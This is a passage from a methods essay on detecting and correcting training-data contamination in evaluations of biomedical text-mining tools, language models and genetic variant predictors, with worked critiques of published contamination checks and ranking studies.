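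GPT-4o beat the fine-tuned baseline on only two of the seven benchmarks, LitCovid (87.3 to 86.1) and the BC5CDR relations (78.1 to 65.0). Those are the two whose labels are known to come from, or appear in, a public database. This is weak grounds for suspecting that GPT-4o saw the labels in training. The LitCovid lead is about one point on a sample of 500 articles, and Zhao and Goto had trouble training the BC5CDR baseline. Letting GPT-4o reason before answering raised its LitCovid score from 74.4 to 87.3, and better reasoning explains that gain more easily than memory does.

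Another of their experiments gives cleaner evidence of real ability. They had GPT-4o annotate 2,361 articles published after April 2024, then trained BioLinkBERT, a much smaller language model, on those annotations alone. No gold annotations existed for these articles, so GPT-4o couldn't have memorised any. The small model reached an F1 of 64.6 on the BC5CDR relations, against 65.0 when trained on the official training set of 500 abstracts. GPT-4o can therefore label new articles well enough to train another model. The result doesn't rule out that memorised annotations raised GPT-4o's own score of 78.1, because the small model might not score that high even with perfect training labels.

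The FTP argument is reasonable for a corpus whose labels exist only in the original file. Before relying on it, an evaluator should find out where the labels came from and search the web for copies.

### Six checks and the access they need

Cheng and colleagues sort contamination checks into three groups by what the evaluator can see. The first group requires access to the training data or the model's internals, the second requires the probabilities the model assigns to words, and the third requires only the model's output, which is usually all that users of commercial models have.

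| Check | Access needed | Common false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for shared word sequences | Training data | Stock phrases and quotations | Paraphrases and translations |
| Test word probabilities | Probabilities from the model | Predictable text | Exposure masked by later training |
| Ask for the rest of an item | Output | Predictable text | Text that the model can't recite |
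| Rebuild a question from its answer choices | Output | Choices that give the question away | Questions that the model can't recall from the choices |
| Swap or remove identifiers | Output | Knowledge of the article from elsewhere | Memory not tied to an identifier |
| Compare items from before and after the training cutoff | Output and reliable dates | Newer items that are harder | Small effects, if few items are new |

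Some developers publish their training data, which evaluators can then search directly. The usual method splits each test item into overlapping sequences of *n* words and looks for them in the data. Cheng and colleagues describe several ways to score the matches. One takes the proportion of an item's sequences that match, another uses only the longest matching stretch, and a third, used by the developers of Llama 2, allows a limited number of mismatched words.

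Exact matching easily misses copies with small changes. "Two patients developed a rash after treatment with sirolimus" contains five sequences of five words, and "rash" is in all of them. If the training data has the same sentence with "fever" instead, the two share eight of nine words but no five-word sequence. Matching shorter sequences would catch this copy but would also produce more chance matches.

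For extraction, it's more useful to search for lines of the annotation file than for the abstracts, because finding the abstracts mostly confirms that they are on the web. Each line combines an article number, a position, a name, a type and an identifier, so hardly any other document would contain it, and a match would show that the labels leaked too. Zhao and Goto examined how open datasets were collected, which is a less direct test than searching them for BioRED.

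Other tests are possible when a model reports word probabilities. Min-K% Prob averages the probabilities of the least likely words in a passage, because text outside the training data usually contains some words that the model rates as very unlikely. Another test compares the probability of a benchmark in its published order with that of shuffled versions. If the order is arbitrary and the model was not trained on the file, it should not rate the published order as more probable. This test would suit annotation files well, unless the articles are sorted by date or number, in which case a model could rate the published order as more probable without having been trained on the file.

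### Asking the model to finish the text

A model that has memorised a passage may be able to complete it from the opening words. In *MedFact*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this check on their benchmark of 2,116 Chinese medical texts, in which models look for factual errors. They gave nine models the first half of each text and compared the continuations with the real second halves. Their main measure was ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. No model averaged more than 0.144, and they took this as support for their claim that the benchmark was largely unseen.

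The check was almost certain to produce low scores, because He and colleagues had language models paraphrase every text while building the benchmark. Even a model that had memorised all the originals could have scored low, since the exact wording was new. A better reason to believe their claim is that the texts came from a company's internal encyclopedia and consultation platforms, which they say had not been made public.

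Completion is also a weak test of text that hasn't been paraphrased. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, tested completion on medical models whose training data is partly known. One was Meditron, a version of Llama 2 trained further on clinical guidelines, abstracts from MEDLINE (the core of PubMed) and full-text articles. The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a passage and counted how often the output matched the original for at least 30 tokens in a row.

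| Text | Llama 2 7B | Meditron 7B | Meditron 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.23% | 10.48% | 21.78% |
| MEDLINE abstracts | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.59% |
| Full-text articles | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.41% |

Meditron is known to have been trained on MEDLINE abstracts, yet it reproduced almost none of them. At its rate of 0.5%, an evaluator who tried 100 of these abstracts would have a 61% chance of finding no match. Li and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 has the same rate because its training data also included MEDLINE. They may be right, but rates this low could also come from stock phrases, and the original LLaMA's rate is only slightly lower, at 0.35%.

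The guidelines were easier to recite partly because they contain repeated text. The researchers read 400 longer matches from the guidelines, and 192 were the same website disclaimer. This test is therefore more likely to detect a benchmark file with many copies online than an abstract that appears on a few pages.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, added a useful control to the completion test. They gave twelve models the first half of each of 180 medical exam questions under two prompts, one naming the benchmark and the other calling the text a medical exam question. A model that had memorised the benchmark under its name should do better with the first prompt. Average ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. Completions were near-verbatim in 10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 without it.

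The control shows that a ROUGE-L of about 22 is normal for these questions. The MedFact test has no such comparison. The control would miss a model that had memorised a question from a website that didn't name the benchmark, because that model would do equally well with both prompts.

### Rebuilding a question from its answer choices

In their main check, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four answer choices and asked it to write the question. Another language model judged whether the result tested the same thing as the original. They used 2,576 questions from three benchmarks. Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt the most questions (26.8%), GPT-5.6 Luna rebuilt 25.9%, and the lowest-scoring model rebuilt 9.3%.

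Although the models couldn't see the questions, inference from the answer choices may explain most of that quarter. Four drugs for the same disease, for instance, reveal much of the question. Two independent runs of a language model reviewed 120 of the accepted reconstructions, and both rated 107 as inferable from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge. Both rated another 10 as not testing the same point as the original, and neither found any that reproduced a distinctive detail. However, the instructions had made such details less likely by asking for a minimal question without invented patient details.

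The judge was fairly reliable, accepting 119 of 120 full paraphrases and none of 156 deliberately mismatched pairs. The reconstruction rate for newly written questions that no model could have seen is missing. It would show how many reconstructions inference alone produces.

Models also answered more accurately when they could rebuild the question (88.4%) than when they could not (81.0%). Without the answer choices, the gap grew from 7.4 points to 14.5. Neither gap can be taken as the effect of memory, since an easy question is easier both to answer and to rebuild. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, the link between rebuilding it and answering it correctly almost disappeared (an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no link). However, this comparison could not detect an effect of memory if every model had seen the question.

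Li and colleagues tried a narrower version, hiding one answer option and asking the model to reproduce it. LLaMA, whose fine-tuning data is known not to overlap with the MedQA benchmark, regenerated 2.8% of the missing options exactly. PMC-LLaMA, which its developers had fine-tuned on MedQA's training questions, regenerated 17.3%, so the check can detect exposure. But when the researchers fine-tuned PMC-LLaMA themselves, their version regenerated only 7.8%, and gpt-oss-20B, a newer model, regenerated 14.2% before they had fine-tuned it. It may have seen MedQA earlier, or it may just be better at predicting plausible options. As models improve, a fixed threshold for this check will produce more false alarms.

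Extraction corpora have no answer choices, so the nearest equivalent test would be to give a model the gold entities for an abstract and ask for its title. This would have the same weakness, because a model could roughly guess the title from "sirolimus, psoriasis, capillary leak syndrome" without having seen the abstract in training.

### Swapping the identifiers

PubMed numbers offer a more direct test of whether a model has linked an article to its labels. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) is a benchmark built from ClinGen, a public resource in which experts judge whether genetic variants cause disease. In one task, a model receives a variant, a disease and the full text of a paper, and must choose the code that the experts assigned to the evidence. For example, "BS3" means strong (S) evidence from functional studies that the variant is benign (B).

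Queen and colleagues considered contamination unlikely because ClinGen's pages show only a paper's PubMed number beside its code, with the definitions of the codes stored elsewhere. To test this, they replaced the paper in the prompt with its PubMed number, and then with a random one. The table shows precision in percent over five answers per item:

| Model | Benign or harmful: paper | Real number | Random number | Full code: paper | Real number | Random number |
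|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.1 | 84.1 | 46.2 | 38.3 | 15.2 | 5.5 |
| Llama 4 | 83.7 | 75.4 | 76.7 | 36.1 | 18.9 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 74.3 | 87.6 | 85.1 | 42.0 | 23.8 | 19.6 |
| Random guessing | 52.4 | – | – | 3.8 | – | – |

The models judged whether the evidence pointed to harm almost as well without the paper as with it, and o4-mini did better without it. The prompt still named the variant and the disease, so the models may have learned from other sources that the variant is harmful. Anyone who saw only the scores with the paper included would overestimate how well the models interpret papers.

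Without the paper, every model did much worse on the full code, so most of that score comes from reading it. Precision was still better than random guessing would give, so knowledge of the variant also helped.

Changing a real PubMed number to a random one lowered GPT-4o's precision on the simpler question from 84.1% to 46.2%, while the other two models barely changed. GPT-4o may have linked the real number to the paper's content, which is text exposure, or to the ClinGen entry, which is label exposure. A wrong number may also have misled it, since its precision fell below random guessing. The test can't separate these explanations, but it weakens the case that labels are safe when they are stored apart from the text, because an identifier can connect the two.

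The same check would be easy to run on BC5CDR. An evaluator could ask the model for the chemical-disease pairs in an article, giving only its PubMed number, and then repeat the request with random numbers. In the actual evaluation, it's safer to leave the numbers out of the prompt.

### Comparing items from before and after the training cutoff

A model can't have been trained on labels created after its training data was collected. Queen and colleagues therefore compared ClinGen entries published before and after November 2024, the latest cutoff among the models they tested. For the full code, GPT-4o's precision fell from 39.3% on the older entries to 26.7% on the newer ones, Llama 4's from 36.8% to 26.7%, and o4-mini's from 43.1% to 28.0%.

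The drops are large, but GPT-4o's drop of 12.6 points is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Its published standard error of 11.4 points is consistent with a sample of only about 15 new entries. The newer entries could also be harder for other reasons, such as less familiar variants. o4-mini's recall rose from 48.7% to 60.0%.

Queen and colleagues sorted the items by the date of the expert judgement, an approach worth copying. A new judgement can cite an old paper, so the model may have seen the text but not the label, and label exposure is the greater worry in extraction. Comparing older and newer judgements in this way requires newly annotated test data, because the abstracts and annotations in all the older biomedical corpora predate current models.

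### How much exposure adds to a score

All of these checks look for signs of exposure, but none measures how much exposure raised a score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured this by controlling the exposure. He created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with a missing value and four options for it. He recorded the correct values in a private list, and they couldn't be worked out from the tasks, so a model that hadn't seen the list had a 25% chance of guessing each one.

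Singh then divided the tasks into halves A and B and trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights added to an existing model) for each model and programming language. One adapter was trained on the answers to half A and the other on the answers to half B. Singh could then score every task twice, once with the adapter trained on its answer and once with the adapter that had the same amount of training on other answers. Because both scores come from the same tasks, the exposed and unexposed items don't differ in difficulty.

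The last column below, calculated from Singh's results, gives the share of answers a model would need to have memorised to reach the exposed score if it guessed the rest.

| Model and task | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Share remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 4% |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 14% |
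| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 6% |

All four gains are well outside the margin of error. But each task contributed 64 training examples (two formats, each repeated 32 times), and the models still memorised only a small share of the answers. The larger model gained more than the smaller one on SQL but less on Python, so evaluators cannot correct contaminated scores by subtracting one fixed amount.

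The gain also depends on how much room there is for improvement. Suppose an extraction tool finds 80% of mentions in new text, and exposure lets it remember 4% to 14% of all mentions regardless of difficulty. Memory then helps only with the 20% it would have missed, and recall rises by about 1 to 3 points. This is only an illustration. Singh trained on the answers directly, at the end of the process, and ran the adapters at reduced strength. A corpus buried among trillions of words might leave a weaker trace, and a developer who fine-tunes on it at full strength could leave a much stronger one. (Whether exposure changes the order of competing models is a separate question, since the rivals may have seen the same items.)

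Li and colleagues found that later training doesn't reliably erase such memories. After fine-tuning on a new task, their medical models retained up to 87% of what they had memorised during further pretraining. The researchers also fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from a hospital system and found 3,192 pieces of protected health information from those records in the output. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model should therefore also ask what data the underlying model was trained on, as with BioREDirect and BioREx.

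### When a check finds nothing

A clean result means little if the check is poor at detecting exposure. Singh cites earlier work in which models trained on paraphrased or translated test items gained an unfair advantage that searches for matching text didn't catch. In his own experiment, models that had seen the answers gained almost as much on paraphrased tasks (6.28 points on average) as on the original wording (6.33). They would therefore have passed a check that some evaluators use, which is to reword a benchmark and treat a stable score as evidence that the model hadn't memorised it.

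An evaluator can test a check on known cases. One way is to fine-tune an open model on some of the test items, with their labels, and run the check on that model. If the check misses this overlap, a negative result for a commercial model is little evidence that the model wasn't trained on the items. Running the check on newly written items shows how often it gives false alarms. These results apply only roughly to a commercial model, because the items may have appeared in a different form or much earlier in its training.

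For extraction, the strongest sign that a model has seen the gold annotations may be that it repeats the annotators' mistakes. A good model can mark "psoriasis" correctly without having seen the annotations, but it is unlikely to make the same errors, such as missing a particular disease or assigning a particular wrong identifier. An evaluator could collect these errors and compare how often they are reproduced by the model and by a tool known not to have trained on the corpus. None of the studies above used this method. It would require a corpus with enough confirmed errors, and it would not detect a model that had learned only the correct labels.

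Evidence about where the test data came from usually counts for more than a failed attempt to make a model recite it. If the texts were never public, or the labels were made after the training cutoff, that rules out most ways the model could have seen them. Without such evidence, the evaluator should report which check they ran, on how many items and with what controls, and avoid calling the benchmark uncontaminated.

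As with any web service, the report should also name the exact model and the date, which Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded for every request. Their completion test found no sign of memorised questions in the models online in September 2026, but it would have to be repeated for any later version.

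## Comparing tools when some were trained on the test data

Inflated scores can still be good enough for choosing the best tool. If memorisation adds five points to every tool's score, the best tool still ranks first. The order changes when a worse tool gains more from memorisation than a better one, and the extra gain is larger than the real difference between them.

As in the first section, overlap raises a tool's recall by *s* × *g*, the share of gold mentions in seen documents times the gap in recall between seen and unseen ones. Suppose tool A leads tool B by *d* on new text. B wins the test anyway if

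*s*(B) × *g*(B) − *s*(A) × *g*(A) > *d*

In that section's worked example, the weaker tool's score was inflated by 0.11, which outweighed the better tool's real lead of 0.05. If both tools had been trained on the same 1,000 abstracts, the better one might have stayed ahead. For instance, with a recall of 0.95 on those abstracts, it would have scored 0.92 against the other tool's 0.91.

Researchers who predict whether genetic variants cause disease have a name for this problem, and several groups have measured what it does to rankings.

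### Type 1 and type 2 circularity

A missense variant is a change in DNA that swaps one amino acid in a protein for another. Some missense variants cause disease and others are harmless, and dozens of programs predict which are which. Developers who train on labelled variants mostly get them from ClinVar, a public database where laboratories record their classifications of variants; HGMD, a licensed database of disease-causing variants; and UniProt, a protein database. Evaluators often get their test data from these databases too.

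Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015) compared ten programs on five datasets in *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants* and described two ways such comparisons go wrong. In type 1 circularity, the same variants are in both the training and test data. In type 2 circularity, the test variants are new, but the training data has other variants from the same proteins, and so the same genes.

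Type 1 is equivalent to testing a text-mining tool on its training documents. Type 2 occurs when a tool can score well by predicting each gene's usual label. Suppose 38 of a gene's 40 training variants cause disease. A program that labels every variant in that gene "harmful", without using any information about the variant itself, is right for 95% of those 40 and probably for most of the gene's test variants. AIMed's random splits allow something similar with protein pairs from the same sentence.

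Grimm and colleagues warn that a comparison that ignores these effects may rank the affected programs first, even above optimised combinations of several programs.

### Seven predictors with and without overlap

Qorri, Takács and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms*, tested directly for type 1 circularity. They collected 1,053 variants from 21 genes, each classified in ClinVar by an expert panel. They then removed every variant that any of seven predictors had been trained on, along with some harmless variants in two breast cancer genes to keep the classes balanced. This left 404 variants.

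Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which also counts true negatives (TN), here the harmless variants that a program correctly calls harmless:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect program has an MCC of 1, and guessing gives about 0. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracies, as are the HumDiv figures for the clean variants. (HumDiv and HumVar are two versions of a program called PolyPhen-2.)

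| Predictor | MCC, 404 clean variants | MCC, all 1,053 | Accuracy, clean variants | Accuracy, the other 649 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNPs&GO | 0.54 | 0.63 | 75.7% | 83.7% |
| HumVar | 0.52 | 0.58 | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| PMut | 0.51 | 0.66 | 75.5% | 87.3% |
| META-SNP | 0.46 | 0.55 | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| PredictSNP | 0.45 | 0.55 | 72.5% | 80.4% |
| HumDiv | 0.45 | 0.52 | 70.3% | 75.8% |
| PhD-SNP | 0.39 | 0.53 | 69.3% | 80.7% |

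All seven tools did better with the overlapping variants included, and PMut moved from third place to first. The gains were uneven, even though all of them had some overlap. PMut was about 12 points more accurate on the other 649 variants than on the clean ones, PhD-SNP was 11 points more accurate, and the two versions of PolyPhen-2 were only about 5 points more accurate.

The change at the top is weak evidence of which leading tool is best, because SNPs&GO got 306 of the clean variants right and HumVar got 304. Ranked by area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead, PMut was already first on those variants.

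The 649 variants may also be easier for any program, since they had been known for long enough to get into training data. Qorri and colleagues left SIFT, an older program, out of this comparison because its training data, which came from a few bacterial and viral proteins and lysozyme, didn't overlap with the test. That lack of overlap would have made SIFT a useful control, because its scores on both sets would have shown how much easier the larger one was. Still, easier variants should help all the programs by roughly similar amounts, so they don't explain very well why PMut gained more than twice as much as PolyPhen-2.

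### Learning the gene instead of the variant

Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, built a predictor that uses no information about a variant except which gene it is in. It gives every variant in a gene the same score, the share of that gene's previously labelled variants that were harmful. On their test data it had an AUROC of 0.74, about as good as the best of the scores based on evolutionary conservation, which measure how little a position has changed between species.

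They also made a balanced test set of 2,140 variants from 504 genes, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless variants in each gene. The gene-only predictor would have an AUROC of 0.5 on this set, because each score it gives would go to as many harmless variants as harmful ones. Many of the real predictors also did worse on the balanced set, particularly those that combine the scores of other programs, but those that hadn't learned from labelled variants, such as AlphaMissense, did not do worse.

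Type 2 circularity can change a ranking, as results for the program FATHMM show. In *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred*, Lin, Wells and colleagues (2024) tested seven predictors on a "pure" set, where all the variants in a gene have the same label, and on a mixed one. FATHMM came first on the pure set, with an MCC of 0.33, but fell to 0.18 on the mixed set (0.07 elsewhere in the paper). Their own program, VariPred, came first on the mixed set with 0.47. They conclude that type 2 circularity doesn't affect VariPred, which may be right, but its MCC on the pure set was −0.15. That is worse than guessing and suggests that the two sets differ in more than their balance of labels.

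Lin and colleagues also retrained VariPred so that no test protein closely resembled a training protein, and its MCC on ClinVar variants fell from 0.75 to 0.65. They couldn't retrain the other tools on the same split. Comparing VariPred's 0.65 with the other tools' ordinary scores would therefore be unfair to VariPred, but using its 0.75 would give readers little idea of how well it works on genes without any labelled variants.

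Whether type 2 circularity is an error depends on the claim. Rastogi and colleagues point out that some genes tolerate changes better than others, so part of the imbalance is biological. The rest comes from which genes and diseases people have chosen to study. A laboratory classifying a new variant in a well-known gene may benefit from a tool that relies on how earlier variants in that gene were classified, but the same tool could perform poorly on a gene that nobody has studied.

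### Removing the training variants of the leading tools

Type 1 circularity can be addressed by deleting the overlapping variants, but with dozens of tools there may be few variants left. In *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, Barbosa, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) compared 39 tools on variants linked to this inherited heart disease. To keep more variants, they chose the ten tools with the best average rank and removed only the variants those ten were trained on.

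The scores fell, as expected. No tool reached 0.9 any more on the paper's scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises tools for missing answers. Only ClinPred, MISTIC, MPC and FATHMM stayed above 0.85.

This treatment is uneven, because the other 29 tools kept whatever advantage they had from overlap. But the bias works against the leaders, and they still beat most of the others, which makes their lead over those tools more convincing.

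Barbosa and colleagues couldn't obtain the full training data for any of the top four tools. FATHMM's harmful variants, and some of MISTIC's, came from HGMD, whose licence kept the developers from publishing the list. The harmless variants used to train FATHMM and MPC weren't available either, nor was any of ClinPred's training data. Barbosa and colleagues tried to rebuild the missing lists from the description in each tool's paper, without knowing whether they had got them right. The test data may therefore still have included some variants that the top four tools were trained on.

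A second test needed no lists because it used only ClinVar variants reported after the tools were developed. FATHMM and MISTIC scored above 0.90 on it, and ClinPred and MPC above 0.80. These scores are reassuring, although the test included very few variants.

Neither test deals with type 2 circularity. The harmful variants in this study come largely from one gene, MYH7, while the harmless ones are spread over many genes, so a tool could do well just by rating MYH7 variants as harmful. I would expect FATHMM, which did much better in Lin and colleagues' pure genes, to benefit most from this.

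### Using only newer variants

Ghosh, Oak and Plon (2017), in *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation*, had already used dates to limit overlap in a larger comparison of 25 programs. REVEL performed best on their main set of 14,819 ClinVar variants, but its developers had trained it on ClinVar and HGMD variants available until October 2015. Ghosh and colleagues therefore retested all the programs on 6,949 variants that ClinVar added between then and December 2016, and on a later set. They also used four sets that excluded the training variants of particular programs.

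The order of the top five hardly changed, and REVEL still came first. So overlap doesn't always produce a false winner, but it took the clean test to show that it hadn't here. Ghosh and colleagues also found that FATHMM did worse on a set with balanced genes, and Lin and colleagues later found the same.

The strictest exclusions are those of Rastogi and colleagues, who tested 60 predictors for CAGI 6, a contest in predicting the effects of genetic variants. The contest closed in October 2021, and they used variants that ClinVar or HGMD added afterwards. They removed:

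- variants that already had a verdict in ClinVar, HGMD or UniProt
- variants in the same codon (the three DNA letters that code for one amino acid) as any of those, because a known verdict is evidence about other changes at the same position
- variants that AlphaMissense's developers had used to decide when to stop training

This left 10,456 variants in 2,115 genes. The study also included only predictors whose developers had not used any later verdicts, which meant asking the developers of one family of programs, whose scores came out in 2023.

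ClinPred and MetaRNN had the highest AUROC, 0.92. This supports ClinPred's good result in the heart-disease study, where its training data was in doubt. Both programs use a variant's frequency in the population, which helps less when the harmless variants are very rare, but even then they beat most of the others.

Even these exclusions can miss some overlap, because a variant may have appeared in a paper or a specialised database before anyone added it to ClinVar. Stricter exclusions also leave less data. When Rastogi and colleagues kept only variants whose ClinVar classification several laboratories agreed on, they had 47 left, too few to rank the tools.

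### When a tool has influenced the labels

Labels assigned after a tool's release can depend on its predictions, and searching its training data would not reveal this. Laboratories that classify variants may count the output of prediction programs as evidence. If a high score from one program helps persuade a laboratory that a variant is harmful, a later test of the program on that variant partly measures agreement with its own earlier prediction.

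In 2017, Ghosh and colleagues could argue that the risk was small because the guidelines gave such predictions little weight. More recent recommendations give some programs' predictions more weight. Rastogi and colleagues therefore warn that predictions may have influenced the newest labels in their data, which would inflate the scores of those programs and of similar ones. The newest labels may be the most exposed to this problem, even though they are the safest against type 1 circularity. Rastogi and colleagues want databases to record the evidence behind each label so that evaluators can leave out the affected variants.

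Text-mining corpora can have the same fault. BioRED's annotators worked partly by correcting PubTator's output. Wherever they left a doubtful answer unchanged, PubTator is scored as correct, and an equally good tool that answered differently may be marked wrong.

### Pathology slides

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found far more overlap in a different field. Their paper, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, examined models that answer questions about scanned tissue slides. Most of the training sets and benchmarks draw on one public collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas, which labels each slide with a code for the hospital, the patient and the slide. Zhang and colleagues matched these codes to calculate the share of test patients who were also in each model's training data.

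| Model | SlideBench accuracy | Patients seen | WSI-VQA accuracy | Patients seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-HWSI | 89.6% | 92.3% | 69.2% | 100% |
| WSI-LLaVA | 82.5% | 92.3% | 54.6% | 100% |
| SlideChat | 81.2% | 0% | 60.1% (filtered) | 80.2% before filtering |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 46.5% | 94.3% | 33.1% | 90.7% |

SlideChat's developers noticed the overlap with WSI-VQA and got the 60.1% by testing their model on a filtered part of that dataset. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers didn't specify the filter or report the accuracy before filtering. Readers therefore can't tell how much the overlap would have raised SlideChat's score, or whether SlideChat is better than WSI-LLaVA, whose 54.6% comes from the full set of questions.

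Zhang and colleagues note that the highest published accuracies belong to models with more than 90% overlap. The table only weakly supports a link between overlap and accuracy, because PathGen-LLaVA had as much overlap and did badly, while SlideChat came close to WSI-LLaVA on SlideBench without sharing any patients with that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also caution that comparing scores across benchmarks confuses leakage with difficulty, since the benchmark with more overlap may have easier questions.

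To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues ran WSI-LLaVA on SlideBench and scored the seen and unseen patients separately. It did 3 to 8 points better on the seen patients in each of four groups of questions. But the groups of unseen patients are tiny. The largest gap, 71.8% against 64.3%, is based on only 14 questions about unseen patients, and one more right answer would have closed it almost completely. The four groups are also not independent, because one contains another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gap is imprecise.

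If the gap is real, and between 3 and 8 points, it would inflate overall accuracy by about 3 to 7 points, because 92.3% of the patients were seen in training. That could easily explain WSI-LLaVA's 1.3-point lead over SlideChat, but probably not MLLM-HWSI's 8.4-point lead.

The audit also found a problem similar to type 2 circularity in WSI-VQA. Its training and test parts share no patients, but every hospital in the test part also appears in the training part. Hospitals stain and scan slides in distinctive ways, so a model could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

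### Forty-seven language models

Xiao and Cheng (2026) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They ranked 47 public models on their answers to 3,691 questions from four general benchmarks, once with the original wording and once with paraphrases. A model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the paraphrases and drop in the second ranking.

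The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. If this is the usual Spearman correlation, a typical model moved about one place. Xiao and Cheng looked for models that had gained more than their peers on a particular benchmark, and confirmed only 3 cases out of 188.

They also showed that the method can detect uneven contamination. They added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions of GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Two of these models fell by 10 and 17 places on the paraphrases, while a model trained only on GSM8K's training questions didn't fall.

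This result has some limitations. Singh's experiment showed that paraphrasing can leave much of the effect of memory in place. Xiao and Cheng partly address this with a third ranking on newly written questions, which had a correlation of 0.972 with the original ranking. The correlation was lower for one benchmark, HellaSwag, at 0.862. Their method also can't detect contamination that helps every model equally, so it is better evidence of the models' order than of how inflated their scores are. A correlation across 47 models of very different ability can also be close to 1 even if the top two change places, and the order of those two is what matters to someone choosing between them.

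### When inflation is even

The language models and the variant predictors differ mainly in how they acquired the test data. Developers of large language models all collect text from much the same web, so a leaked benchmark tends to end up in the training data of many models. In the formula at the start of this section, *s* is then similar for all of them, and their ranking stays the same as long as *g* is similar too.

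Published extraction tools are usually in the opposite situation, because their developers each choose a few different corpora to train on. For example, AIONER was trained on BC5CDR and GLiNER-BioMed's basic model was not, so *s* is large for AIONER and zero for the GLiNER-BioMed model. A finding about 47 language models gives no reassurance that such a comparison is fair.

Equal overlap with the test data doesn't guarantee equally inflated scores either. PMut and PolyPhen-2 both had overlap, but their scores gained very different amounts, so an evaluator can't assume the ranking is reliable just because every tool was trained on some of the test data.

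### Marking the comparison table

A comparison should mark every score from a tool that was trained on the test data, and rank tools only on data that none of them were trained on, as Sänger and colleagues did.

Applied to finding disease names, without linking them, the marks for three tools discussed earlier look like this:

| Tool | BC5CDR | NCBI-Disease | MedMentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIONER | trained | trained | clean |
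| BERN2 | clean | trained | clean |
| SciSpacy, BC5CDR model | trained | clean | clean |

Only the MedMentions scores can be used to rank all three tools. The table shouldn't include an average over its three columns, because the average would combine memorisation and ability to generalise in different proportions for each tool.

The marks depend on the task. If the evaluator also scores the identifiers, BERN2's cell for BC5CDR changes to "trained" because of its linking component. "Trained" should cover development data and corpora built from the same texts with the same labels. If the developers haven't disclosed their training data, the cell should be marked "unknown" and can't count as clean.

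If only part of a corpus overlaps with the tools' training data, the evaluator can remove every item that any of the tools learned from and score all the tools on the rest. This can remove much of the data. Qorri and colleagues lost 62% of their variants, though some of those were harmless variants removed for balance. All the tools also need to answer the same items. In the CAGI 6 data, one predictor gave no score for 37% of the variants, and most predictors did better on the variants that every predictor had scored, which suggests that the skipped ones were harder.

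Scores marked for overlap can stay in the table, because they are still informative when the tool that trained on the test data loses. If BERN2 beat AIONER at finding diseases in BC5CDR, the win would count, since AIONER had the advantage of training on that corpus. If BERN2 lost, the result wouldn't show which tool is better on new text.

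## Building a fresh test set and reporting the result

Sometimes no existing corpus will do. The developers of one tool or another may have trained on all the suitable ones, or the clean ones may look nothing like the texts a user wants to process. An evaluator then has four options:

| Option | Main cost | What the score shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared documents from the test | A few hours of matching, given a list of the training data | Performance on the rest of that corpus | The rest may come from a corpus the tool learned from |
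| Retrain the tool without them | Code, training data and computing time | Performance of the method | The downloaded model may do better or worse |
| Test on later documents | Finding or making labels for them | Performance on recent texts of that kind | New documents can repeat old text |
| Annotate a sample of the target texts | Days or weeks of expert time | Performance on the texts the user cares about | Small samples and annotators' mistakes |

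Removing overlapping documents works well when the overlap is accidental, as when two corpora share some abstracts. But if the developers trained their tool on two thirds of a corpus, testing on the remaining third still gives only an in-corpus score.

Later documents are safer, but they can repeat older content. In *BioPulse-QA*, Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on questions about drug labels, clinical trials and guidelines released after the models' training cutoff of December 2023. One sample question asks for the starting dose of Iclusig, a leukaemia drug that US regulators first approved in 2012, so a model could know the answer from an older label.

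The later documents also need labels. Databases sometimes supply them, as ClinVar did for newly classified gene variants, but nobody routinely marks every disease name in new abstracts. An evaluator who tests name recognition on later documents therefore usually has to annotate them, and may as well choose the texts that matter most.

Annotation time depends mainly on the task. For BioRED, Luo and colleagues report that 20 abstracts took each annotator about 2 hours for the entities and 8 hours for the relations. At that rate, two people who each annotate the same 100 abstracts would need a combined 20 hours for entities or 80 hours for relations. The entity figure is probably too low for anyone starting from unmarked text, because these annotators were correcting existing annotations.

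### The BioCreative VIII test set

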